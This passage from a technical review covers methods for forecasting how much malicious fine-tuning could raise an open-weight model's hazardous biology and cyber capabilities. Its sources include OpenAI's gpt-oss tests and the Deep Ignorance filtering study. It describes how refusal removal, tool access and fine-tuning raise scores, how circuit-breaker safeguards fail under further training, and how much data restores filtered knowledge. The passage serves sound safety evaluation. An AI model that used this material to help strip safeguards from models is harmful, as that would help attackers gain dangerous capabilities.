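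Even these correlations make the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because a method can rank models correctly while predicting every loss wrongly. The correlations also vary between tasks. With 1/512 of the data, the straight-line method's correlation was 0.91 on summarisation but only 0.46 on instruction-following, where it had been 0.91 with an eighth of the data. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method gets worse when every available point lies in the slow phase.

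They noticed that almost all their models entered the faster phase once the test loss fell below 2.2, but they have no explanation. An evaluator might treat a loss above 2.2 as a warning that the curve could still steepen. However, loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so the 2.2 threshold may not apply to other models.

*LENSLLM* (2025) describes the same two phases, but not every learning curve starts slowly. Adding a constant to the amount of fine-tuning data in Barnett's law would allow for a slow start, but the constant hardly improved his predictions for the encyclopedia, where the loss was already falling substantially between 10 and 1,100 tokens. Lin and colleagues suggest that Hernandez and colleagues did not see the slow phase because even their smallest datasets were too large.

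### Laws with several bends

Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible formula, which joins several power laws with smooth bends:

y = a + b · x^−c₀ · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ · fᵢ)

Here y is a measure of performance, such as loss or error rate, and x is the amount of data or another quantity that researchers scale up. The symbol ∏ means that the formula contains one bracket for each bend. For each bend, dᵢ is the position, cᵢ is the change in slope and fᵢ sets how gradual the bend is. The late bend in the first table has d = 30, c = 0.5 and f = 0.2. Because c can be negative, the formula can also describe curves where performance gets worse for a while.

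This flexibility requires a lot of data. A formula with one bend has six constants and each further bend adds three, so five fine-tuning runs are too few to determine the constants for even one bend. Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of bends by setting aside the largest of the runs available for fitting and checking which number best predicts their results, but this leaves even fewer runs for the fit.

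On a benchmark of existing results, their formula gave the best predictions for 69% of 72 image-recognition curves and 75% of 20 language curves. Lee and colleagues later compared it with simpler formulas on a wider set. The table gives the typical error on the held-out part of each curve, where 0.04 means the prediction was off by about 4%.

| Held-out curves | Pure power law | With a floor | With a flat start and a floor | With several bends | Lee and colleagues' network |
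|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 image-recognition | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| 44 language | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| 192 language-model | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.027 |
| 16 that fall, rise and fall again | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

On the image curves, the formula with several bends was most often the most accurate, but its average error was almost the same as the flat-start formula's because it occasionally missed by a lot. On the 192 language-model curves, it did worse than all the simpler formulas. It was clearly the best only for curves that rise partway through. An evaluator cannot tell in advance which kind of curve a hazardous domain will have, so no formula is a safe default. Few of these results come from fine-tuning on increasing amounts of data, which is the case that matters for an attacker.

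The method with the lowest errors uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula. Lee and colleagues trained it on 1.6 million artificial curves, some with bends and some with rising sections, to predict a range of likely continuations from the start of a real curve. But they chose the artificial curves so that one falling steadily at its last known point would usually continue without a new bend. They reasoned that unexpected bends are too hard to predict and that allowing for them would make the ranges too wide. That choice is sensible for planning a training budget, but an unexpected bend is the main danger for a safety claim, so an evaluator should not treat the top of such a range as the worst case.

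No curve-fitting method can completely solve this problem. Caballero and colleagues trained a small model on 4-digit addition and found a sharp improvement at around 415 training examples. They averaged over 1,000 runs at every dataset size, yet they could predict the rest of the curve only when their measurements extended to at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed measurements up to 415 examples. To rule out a late jump in capability, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the curve, such as an understanding of what the task requires.

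### When more data makes results worse

Some learning curves fall, rise to a peak, and then fall again. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) works out an example for a simple kind of fine-tuning that changes only a model's last layer. If the layer uses d features and there are N training examples, the error falls as N^−α while N is well below d, peaks when N is close to d, and then falls in proportion to 1/N. With α = 0.5, a tenfold increase in data cuts the error by 68% well before the peak and by 90% well after it.

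An evaluator whose largest runs were still on the rise to the peak might conclude that fine-tuning had stopped working, even though results would improve past the peak. The height of the peak depends on the regularisation, so repeating the largest runs with stronger regularisation is a reasonable check.

Results on actual tasks can also decline. *PRISM* (2026) continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of mathematics and code. After 10.5 billion tokens, the model's average mathematics score had risen from 26.3 to 40.2 and its code score from 1.3 to 9.6. After 31.5 billion, the mathematics score was 42.4, but the code score had fallen to 7.6. Extending the early gains would have greatly overestimated both later scores. An attacker could stop training at the best point, so evaluators should report the highest score along the curve as well as the last one.

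### From one model to its successor

Evaluators also extend results from one model to the next, since a test on a current model often has to inform decisions about its successor. The transfer-gap law predicts that longer pretraining always lowers the loss after fine-tuning, if only slightly. This pattern did not hold for a 1-billion-parameter model that Springer and colleagues studied. Its results after instruction tuning improved with more pretraining at first, then declined, and at 3 trillion tokens were about the same as at 1.5 trillion. An evaluator who extrapolated from the earlier improvement would have predicted a further gain instead of a decline.

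How much overtraining hinders an attacker depends on which abilities get worse. Springer and colleagues also pretrained 30-million-parameter models on up to 128 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on six datasets, choosing the best learning rate each time. Very long pretraining eventually raised the loss on general web text for four of the datasets, but raised the loss on the fine-tuned task for only two. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) similarly reports that, with longer pretraining, loss on text like the fine-tuning data kept falling, while loss on a different set of conversations levelled off or rose slightly. So overtraining gives little protection against an attacker who wants a narrow skill, and perhaps somewhat more if the hazardous task also requires broad abilities that fine-tuning damages.

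The cause may be the training schedule more than the amount of pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured how much small random changes to a model's weights alter its predictions. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, this sensitivity stayed flat while the developers kept the learning rate constant. When they began to lower the rate, the sensitivity rose sharply and the model began to lose more of its general abilities in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues describe this evidence as convincing but correlational. They did not measure test performance on the fine-tuned task, which an attacker would care about most.

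If the schedule is responsible, a curve measured on one model may not hold for a successor of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. Researchers are already looking for pretraining recipes that make models easier to fine-tune. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares nine versions of a 1-billion-parameter model and finds that stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improves results after fine-tuning. The best version after pretraining was not always the best after fine-tuning.

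*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes an optimizer that makes models less sensitive to changes in their weights, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes never lowering the learning rate. A developer who adopts either method for ordinary commercial reasons could make the next model more responsive to hazardous data than one would expect from tests on the current model. It is safest to repeat at least a few fine-tuning runs on every new model.

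### What to report with a forecast

An evaluator who extends a learning curve should report a range for the prediction, how far the prediction lies beyond the largest measured run, and how well the same method predicted larger runs when fitted only to smaller ones.

The range has to reflect uncertainty about the formula. Barnett's intervals come from refitting one formula to random resamples of his runs, so they show how much the constants might vary if that formula is right. If it is wrong, the interval can be narrow and far from the truth. Lee and colleagues tested this by scoring forecasts by the probability they gave to the actual outcomes. On the curves that fall, rise and fall again, their network scored 2.6, while ranges built around a pure power law scored −10.6 because they gave the actual outcomes almost no probability.

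A simple remedy is to fit several formulas and report the spread of their predictions. For the three curves in the first table, the evaluator would report a loss of 1.0 to 2.0 nats at 100,000 examples, ten times as many as in the largest run. If an inability claim holds at 2.0 nats but not at 1.0, the measurements do not support it.

The held-out test should extrapolate by about the same factor as the forecast. An evaluator with runs from 100 to 10,000 examples can fit the curve to the runs up to 1,000 and predict the result at 10,000. A small error is some reason to trust the method up to 100,000 examples, but hardly any reason to trust it at 10 million.

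When the range is too wide to be useful, the best response is usually a larger run. Lee and colleagues had their network choose each new measurement where the network was least certain, and its predictions improved steadily. In the example, a run with 30,000 examples would have a loss of 2.14 nats under the pure power law, 2.19 with the floor and 1.99 with the bend, so it would probably reveal the bend. It could still miss a sharp bend that begins at 40,000 examples. Because proxy data are harmless and often plentiful, such a run may require little more than computing time.

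## From lower loss to dangerous capability

Most of the laws so far predict loss, but an evaluator has to decide whether a model could help someone do something dangerous. To do this, the evaluator must estimate a test score from the model's loss on hazardous text, then estimate success at a real task from that score.

Researchers prefer loss because it falls smoothly and reflects small improvements that a test score can miss. Suppose a model must produce a 20-token answer exactly to get a question right. If its average loss on those tokens is L, its probability of answering correctly is e^(−20L).

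| Loss per token (nats) | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005% |
| 0.3 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 37% |

Lowering the loss from 0.5 to 0.3 barely changes the score, but lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the score from almost zero to about one in seven.

Average loss also doesn't show which tokens improved. Suppose one token in a hundred carries a crucial fact, and fine-tuning raises the model's probability for those tokens from 5% to 50%. The loss on them falls by 2.3 nats, but the average falls by only 0.023, far less than the typical error of 0.126 nats in Barnett's forecasts. A model that learned only the style and layout of the documents could show a larger fall.

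### How often test scores follow loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often scores follow loss in practice. They reanalysed results from Gadre and colleagues (2024), who had pretrained models of different sizes on several text collections and scored them on 46 tests. In the best case, the score follows

y = a · e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss on held-out text and a, b and c are fitted constants. Plotting the score against e^(cx) then gives a straight line, which researchers can extend to larger models.

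Only 18 of the 46 tests, or 39%, fitted such a line closely. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, and the tests seem to have been sorted by how their plots looked, so someone else might get a somewhat different percentage. Like the late bends in learning curves, the sudden jumps matter most for a safety decision.

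Small changes in the experimental setup could alter the trend. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, models pretrained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the models pretrained on C4 appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering conversational questions about a passage, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reversed which collection looked better.

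Lourie and colleagues also compared results on ten tests that a second research group had used with different models and question formats. On CommonsenseQA, the scores changed direction in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The two versions of the test offered different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second group's results, but only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

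The 39% comes from one collection of pretrained models and their loss on general text. An evaluator would use fine-tuned models and loss on text from the hazardous domain, so the 39% is not the probability that a hazardous test will be predictable.

There is also good evidence that loss can predict scores. Lourie and colleagues cite several studies in which models with the same pretraining loss tended to get the same scores, despite differences in size and amount of training. The two sets of findings are compatible if the relationship between loss and scores holds while the data and the test format stay fixed. Fine-tuning on hazardous material changes the data, so the relationship may not hold in that case.

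### When translation gets worse as loss improves

Measuring loss on the target text itself does not always solve the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of languages and fine-tuned checkpoints on translation. They measured the loss on translations and the BLEU score, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

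When half the pretraining text was English and half was in the language the model would translate into, both measures improved steadily. The BLEU score followed

BLEU = (log(A · D_p^α))^β

where D_p is the amount of pretraining data and A, α and β are fitted constants. The same formula fitted several tests of question answering and reasoning.

When models were pretrained only on English and then fine-tuned on 42 million or 210 million tokens to translate into French, the BLEU score followed the formula at first, then fluctuated and sometimes fell as pretraining continued, even though the loss kept improving. COMET, a second measure of translation quality, behaved like BLEU, so the result does not seem to be caused by BLEU's reliance on counting word sequences.

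A poor match between pretraining and task did not always cause this. With English-only pretraining, BLEU kept following the formula for translation into German and Romanian. For German, it did so even when the pretraining text was entirely French or Romanian. Isik and colleagues describe the English-only mismatch as moderate but do not explain why French was different. One possibility is that loss is computed for each word given the correct preceding words, whereas a translating model continues from its own earlier words, including its mistakes.

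It is unclear how long the fine-tuning ran. The paper gives 300 steps, which would cover at most about 40 million tokens, less than the smallest French dataset. The reported running times suggest closer to 300,000 steps, in which case the model would have seen that dataset hundreds of times. This repetition might have contributed to the falling scores, although the even smaller German and Romanian datasets did not produce the same effect.

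An evaluator who infers hazardous capability from loss could overestimate or underestimate it. A model's loss on laboratory protocols might fall without the model getting better at writing a working protocol, and two models with equal loss might differ considerably in what they can do.

### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

If average loss hides the important tokens, one remedy is to weight them more heavily. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, multiply the loss on each token by a learned weight and add up the results to get a capability score, C. They then convert C into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

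accuracy = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(C − β)))

Here γ is the accuracy expected from guessing, and α and β are fitted constants. To find the weights, they add a small scoring layer to a language model whose other parameters stay fixed. They fit the curve to the known accuracies of existing models, adjust the scoring layer to reduce the remaining errors, and repeat.

The method needs only 550 short texts. Ge and colleagues applied it to more than 50 open models and six benchmarks. They learned the weights from smaller models and used them to predict the accuracy of larger ones. They report a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

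An evaluator could learn such weights for a hazardous test by running it securely on many existing models, without fine-tuning any. But the weights might not give accurate predictions for fine-tuned models. They reflect patterns among models trained on large, broad datasets, whereas a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset could memorise the heavily weighted tokens without gaining the skill. The evaluator would have to check the predictions on some fine-tuned models whose target scores are known.

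### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning avoids the conversion from loss to score because it trains on success directly. The model attempts a task, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-reward ones more likely. An attacker could use reinforcement learning, and Wallace and colleagues used it in their biology tests on gpt-oss.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped law to the share of mathematics problems that a model solves:

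R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate at 100,000.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe. While Khatri and colleagues were still developing theirs, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. An attacker with a better recipe could therefore exceed an evaluator's estimated ceiling, even if that estimate was correct for the evaluator's own recipe.

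*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng et al., 2025) instead fits a power law to the failure rate, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. This curve puts no ceiling on performance, so it implies that enough training would eventually solve every problem.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts from an S-shaped law, which has a ceiling, with forecasts from a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has none. Fitted to the first 200 training steps, both matched the results almost equally well. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped law predicted. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable, but those for coding and planning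 were less so.

Success in the training domain was also a poor guide to other domains. The same mathematics training changed the scores of two models, Qwen and Gemma, in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. Tan and colleagues found that almost nothing transferred from mathematics to coding or science, and that larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A proxy that works in reinforcement learning on one model may therefore be useless or harmful on another.

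The number of attempts also matters. On a planning task called BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. On several mathematics tests, the training improved results with one attempt but worsened them with 1,024. An attacker who can check answers easily, for instance by running code, may care about the best of a thousand attempts, while one who has to test each answer in a laboratory cares much more about the first.

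### Can reinforcement learning have an effective-data measure?

The 2021 definition of effective data transferred needs a learning curve from random initial weights. Reinforcement learning for language models has no such curve in practice. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that a randomly initialized model would hardly ever earn a reward, so developers always start from a pretrained one.

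Video games are different because small networks can learn them from scratch. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) defines an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute needed to train any model in a family to the same game score. Intrinsic performance is very close to total effective data, since both convert performance into the resources a model trained from scratch would need. The conversion also smooths out uneven scoring. In the shooting game StarPilot, reaching 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little more skill.

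In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) instead treated each game level as a contest between two agents and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. Ratings rose predictably with compute over a hundredfold extrapolation, while raw game scores did not extrapolate well. But a rating shows only which agent is better, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether either agent can complete a dangerous task. Zheng and colleagues also argue that not every environment will have a scaling law.

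For language models, an evaluator could use a weaker pretrained model as the reference. Shen and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Over the range they measured, the success rate followed

R = R_ref + B · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

where R_ref is the success rate at a chosen amount of reinforcement-learning compute, C_ref, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase. Lower pretraining loss predicted a higher R_ref, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in size. More pretraining data went with a larger B. They saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics.

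Shen and colleagues do not define effective compute, but their law makes it possible. Setting the success rates of a weaker model (w) and a stronger one (s) equal gives

log₁₀(C_w / C_ref) = [R_s − R_w + B_s · log₁₀(C_s / C_ref)] / B_w

where R_s and R_w are the two models' success rates at C_ref. Suppose the stronger model solves 40% of puzzles at the reference compute and gains 10 points per tenfold increase, while the weaker one solves 30% and gains 5 points. The weaker model then needs 100 times the reference compute to reach 40%. If the stronger model gets ten times the reference compute and reaches 50%, the weaker one needs 1,000 times as much as that. If the weaker model's ceiling is below 50%, no amount is enough.

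An evaluator could also measure an exchange rate between proxy and target tasks, much as with text. This would require a grader for the hazardous task, and that grader may be as hard to build as the dataset.

The evaluator would also have to choose what to count. In fine-tuning on text, the natural unit is a token or an example. In reinforcement learning, a model can attempt one problem many times and learn something new each time. Tan and colleagues found that, with the total amount of training fixed, reusing each problem up to 25 times caused no significant loss of performance, but reusing it 100 times led to overfitting. Counting only distinct problems could therefore give an effective-data figure 25 times smaller than counting every use of a problem, for practically the same performance. Compute is less ambiguous, but it doesn't measure how many hazardous problems an attacker would have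 to collect.

### From a test score to work in a laboratory

Even a perfect forecast of a test score would not show whether someone could use the model to do the real task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this question in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They produced a harmless virus that carries a fluorescent protein.

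The researchers gave 76 participants internet access only, and gave another 77 internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with model access (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, and the difference was not significant (P = 0.76).

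When the researchers counted everyone, no individual task showed a significant difference either. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). That difference was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% with models and 62.5% without).

The trial was too small to rule out that the models helped, because only 6.6% of the internet group finished the core tasks, while Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8%. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 250 people in each group.

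A later analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that model access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with model access slightly reducing success, having no effect or substantially increasing it. Participants with model access also got further through the tasks, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

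The effect looks much larger on computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to a model raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds, since the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the gap between their results can't be used to convert test scores into laboratory success. But it suggests that an evaluator shouldn't expect a threefold improvement on written questions to triple success in a laboratory.

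Some obstacles in the trial came from the models, which often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents. A more capable model might get these right. Other obstacles concerned physical technique and how people used the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of those with model access never uploaded an image. Better models may help with these obstacles too, for example by giving clearer guidance or prompting users to upload a photograph, but the trial can't be used to estimate how much.

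Developers have since released much more capable models, so the result is not evidence that current models give novices little help. Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate worst-case risk or what models could do with additional tools. The trial compared ordinary models with the internet and involved no fine-tuning on hazardous data, so it did not measure the attacker's gain. The participants were also novices, while someone who can collect specialist data and fine-tune a model may know much more about the subject or have expert help.

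To measure that gain directly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use either the original model or the fine-tuned one. Tracking each person's progress through the steps would make the trial more informative, because few people are likely to finish the whole sequence.

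## What fine-tuning tests in hazardous domains have measured

Since 2025, several teams have fine-tuned models for hazardous domains and measured how the models' scores changed. In the two main studies of language models, the researchers did not fit a learning curve over the amount of data or use one to estimate an attacker's gain. A study of protein models comes closer, because the researchers had the withheld data and could measure how much of it was needed to restore a filtered model.

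### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how capable a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had a seven-figure computing budget and could do a lot of further training, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best internal reinforcement-learning methods to raise the model's scores as high as they could, first in biology and then in cybersecurity.

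Most of the biology data and most of the tests were benign, so the study mainly measured a proxy gain. One test, a set of free-response questions about creating biological threats, is closer to a target test, so the gain on it is closer to a transferred gain. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that training on harmless data can raise scores on hazardous tasks.

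Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four external tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points above the open-weight rival DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

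The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles where the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. The tests used harder, professional-level challenges and five simulated networks. The gain they measured was again a proxy gain, and it was close to zero. The model's score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

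Wallace and colleagues plotted a biology score against the number of training steps on a fixed dataset, so the plot shows the effect of training for longer, not of having more data. The 264 challenges give only one point on a learning curve, and an evaluator can't tell from that what effect training on 5,000 would have.

The study lists its small training sets among its limits. The cybersecurity set covered cryptography well but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The study also acknowledges that many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Further pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out might therefore have added more than reinforcement learning did.

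### Subtracting the end of refusals

Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from better use of a web browser. To find out what the biology data added, an evaluator has to subtract the browser's share as well as the effect of refusals, as these invented scores on a hazardous test show:

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| As released, refusing nearly every question | 0% |
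| After refusals end | 40% |
| With a browser as well | 48% |
| After training on biology data as well | 52% |

The biology data added only 4 points of the 52-point total gain. An evaluator who drew a learning curve from 0% to 52% could wrongly conclude that more biology data would keep raising the score steeply, because 40 of the points come from a change that an attacker can make only once and without any biology data.

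The total still matters for judging the danger, because the attacker gets all 52 points. An evaluator should use the final score to judge what the model can do now, but should start any extrapolation over data from the score of the version that doesn't refuse, with the same tools.

The cybersecurity results needed almost no such correction. The original gpt-oss never refused on those tests. After training, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up helpful information only 4% of the time. The small change in its score is therefore a fairly direct measure of what the model learned from the 264 challenges.

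Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw came from weak general skills. For example, the model lost time on slow commands, misused tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. A later model without these weaknesses might gain much more from the same challenges, so their result is not a good measure of what a different model would learn from them.

### An extrapolation over attempts, not data

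The study does contain one extrapolation. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. They fitted this formula to the success rates for smaller numbers of attempts:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If attempts are independent, α is 1, and a 75% success rate after 367 attempts implies a p of 0.4%. If α is 0.5, the same result implies a p of 7%, and doubling the number of attempts would raise the success rate from 75% to 86%.

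The formula approaches 100% for any p above zero, so it assumes the model would eventually solve every challenge. If some challenges are beyond the model, the estimate of 367 could be far too low. The formula also holds the model fixed while the number of attempts grows, so the estimate doesn't show what more training data would do. Wallace and colleagues note that hundreds of attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

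### What 305 million tokens did not restore

*Deep Ignorance* reports a more controlled experiment. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They filtered biothreat-related text out of the training data for some models and left the data unfiltered for one. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

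They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related scientific text, or two passes over 24,453 documents. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on general text from Wikipedia. This left the filtered models' biothreat scores unchanged, so further training alone does not restore the missing knowledge. By contrast, circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to scramble a model's processing of harmful text, quickly failed under the same Wikipedia training.

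The documents and test questions are harmless stand-ins for real biothreat information, so for biothreats the measured gain is a proxy gain. But the filter was designed to remove the same kind of text as the fine-tuning documents, so the experiment comes close to measuring the attacker's gain from the removed text.

The data equivalent of the removed text is the amount of fine-tuning after which a filtered model matches the unfiltered one. The researchers plotted scores during fine-tuning but did not fit the curves or calculate this amount. They describe the filtered models as resistant up to about 300 million tokens. If this means the filtered models never caught up, the removed text was worth more than 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. The original wording fits such a lower limit better, but Maiwald and colleagues cite the same result as showing that recovery takes up to 305 million tokens,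 which would make the figure an upper limit.

Even as a lower limit, it is not very informative. If the removed documents were of average length, the strict filter took out about 47 billion tokens, roughly 150 times the amount used in fine-tuning. The result is therefore consistent with each fine-tuning token being worth anything up to about 150 removed tokens. Much of the removed text was probably harmless biology, because the strict filter relied on keywords. A more careful filter removed only 5.0% of the documents in the final stage, compared with 9.4% for the strict filter.

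The limit also applies only to the attacks the researchers tried. They acknowledge that other attacks could probably extract more, so an attacker might need fewer than 305 million tokens.

An attacker would also have to collect the data. The researchers took their documents and test questions from a project that had cost over 200,000 US dollars, and collecting real hazardous data would require scarcer expertise. They did not measure how an attacker's success depends on the effort put into collecting data.

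### How guessable questions distort a curve

The public version of the biothreat test has four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. A model that started at 25% and picked up this habit in fine-tuning would gain 21 points without learning any biology.

Gains from choosing long answers would badly distort a data equivalent. The researchers trained their unfiltered model until it reached 50% on the public test. If a filtered model rose from 25% to 46% this way, it would close 84% of the gap to the unfiltered model, and a small amount of fine-tuning data would seem to have replaced most of the removed text.

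Guessing can also hide real learning. Suppose a model already chooses the longest answer and then learns the answers to a fifth of the questions. Its score rises from 46% to about 57%, a gain of 11 points. A model that had been guessing at random would gain 15 points from the same knowledge, rising from 25% to 40%.

The researchers used two corrected tests. In the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. In the second, they kept 1,076 questions but had the model rate each answer separately so that it could not compare the options.

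These corrections may not have removed every cue. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biothreats. They expected the models' scores to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit remaining cues in the questions. Adding a control that uses false text from the right subject to one that uses general text can therefore help show how much of a gain comes from familiarity with the subject's language.

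### Why halving the biology data made no visible difference

By contrast, Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering biology text from the pretraining data of OpenAI's gpt-oss had no substantial effect. The model was pretrained on only about half as much text from several biology datasets as o4-mini, another OpenAI model with similar general abilities. When they removed refusals from both models, the two performed similarly on biology tests.

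The simplest explanation is that half the data is still a lot of data. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for web text, halving a dataset raises the loss by about 7%, whereas removing 99% of it raises the loss by about 55%. Transfer from other text would make both effects smaller. A change of 7% or less could easily go unnoticed on tests whose margins of error are several points wide. The effect of the much more thorough removal in *Deep Ignorance* would be easier to detect.

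The comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini is also less controlled than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, whose models share an architecture and a training budget. gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many ways, any of which could offset a small loss of biology knowledge. OpenAI applied a filter for hazardous documents to gpt-oss, but the comparison tests only the effect of halving the ordinary biology data, so it isn't evidence that the filter failed.

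Casper and colleagues, two of whom also led *Deep Ignorance*, suggest that the success of filtering may depend on how developers do it. They point out that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, which makes precise comparisons difficult. One such detail is how much relevant text the filter misses, since scattered medical phrases seem to have helped Rathi and Radford's document-filtered models a lot.

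The tests also differ. *Deep Ignorance* measures recall of facts, while several of OpenAI's tests require the model to find mistakes in laboratory work, which depends partly on general reasoning. Allowing browsing would make the effect of filtering even harder to see, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

All of these differences may have contributed, but the amount of data removed is probably the most important, because it could explain the results on its own. Wallace and colleagues also suggest that an attacker might not gain much quickly by pretraining gpt-oss on more biology text. That is plausible for text similar to what the model has already seen, but it may not be true of the hazardous documents that the filter removed.

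### A data equivalent for withheld viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues restored their filtered protein models by fine-tuning them on target data, then tested them on the target domain. The improvement they measured is therefore the attacker's gain, but only for predicting viral proteins. They caution that no benchmark yet connects such predictions to actual harm.

They report the cost of recovery as compute and did not fit a curve. But since they give the number of tokens per step and checked the models at fixed intervals, their results can be converted into data. For one large group of viral proteins, the filtered models caught up with the unfiltered ones after these amounts of fine-tuning:

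| Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | less than 130 million |
| 150 million | 260 to 390 million |
| 650 million | 920 million to 1.05 billion |
| 3 billion | 790 million to 1.3 billion |

Larger models improved more per step, but filtering had also left them further behind, so they generally needed more tokens to catch up.

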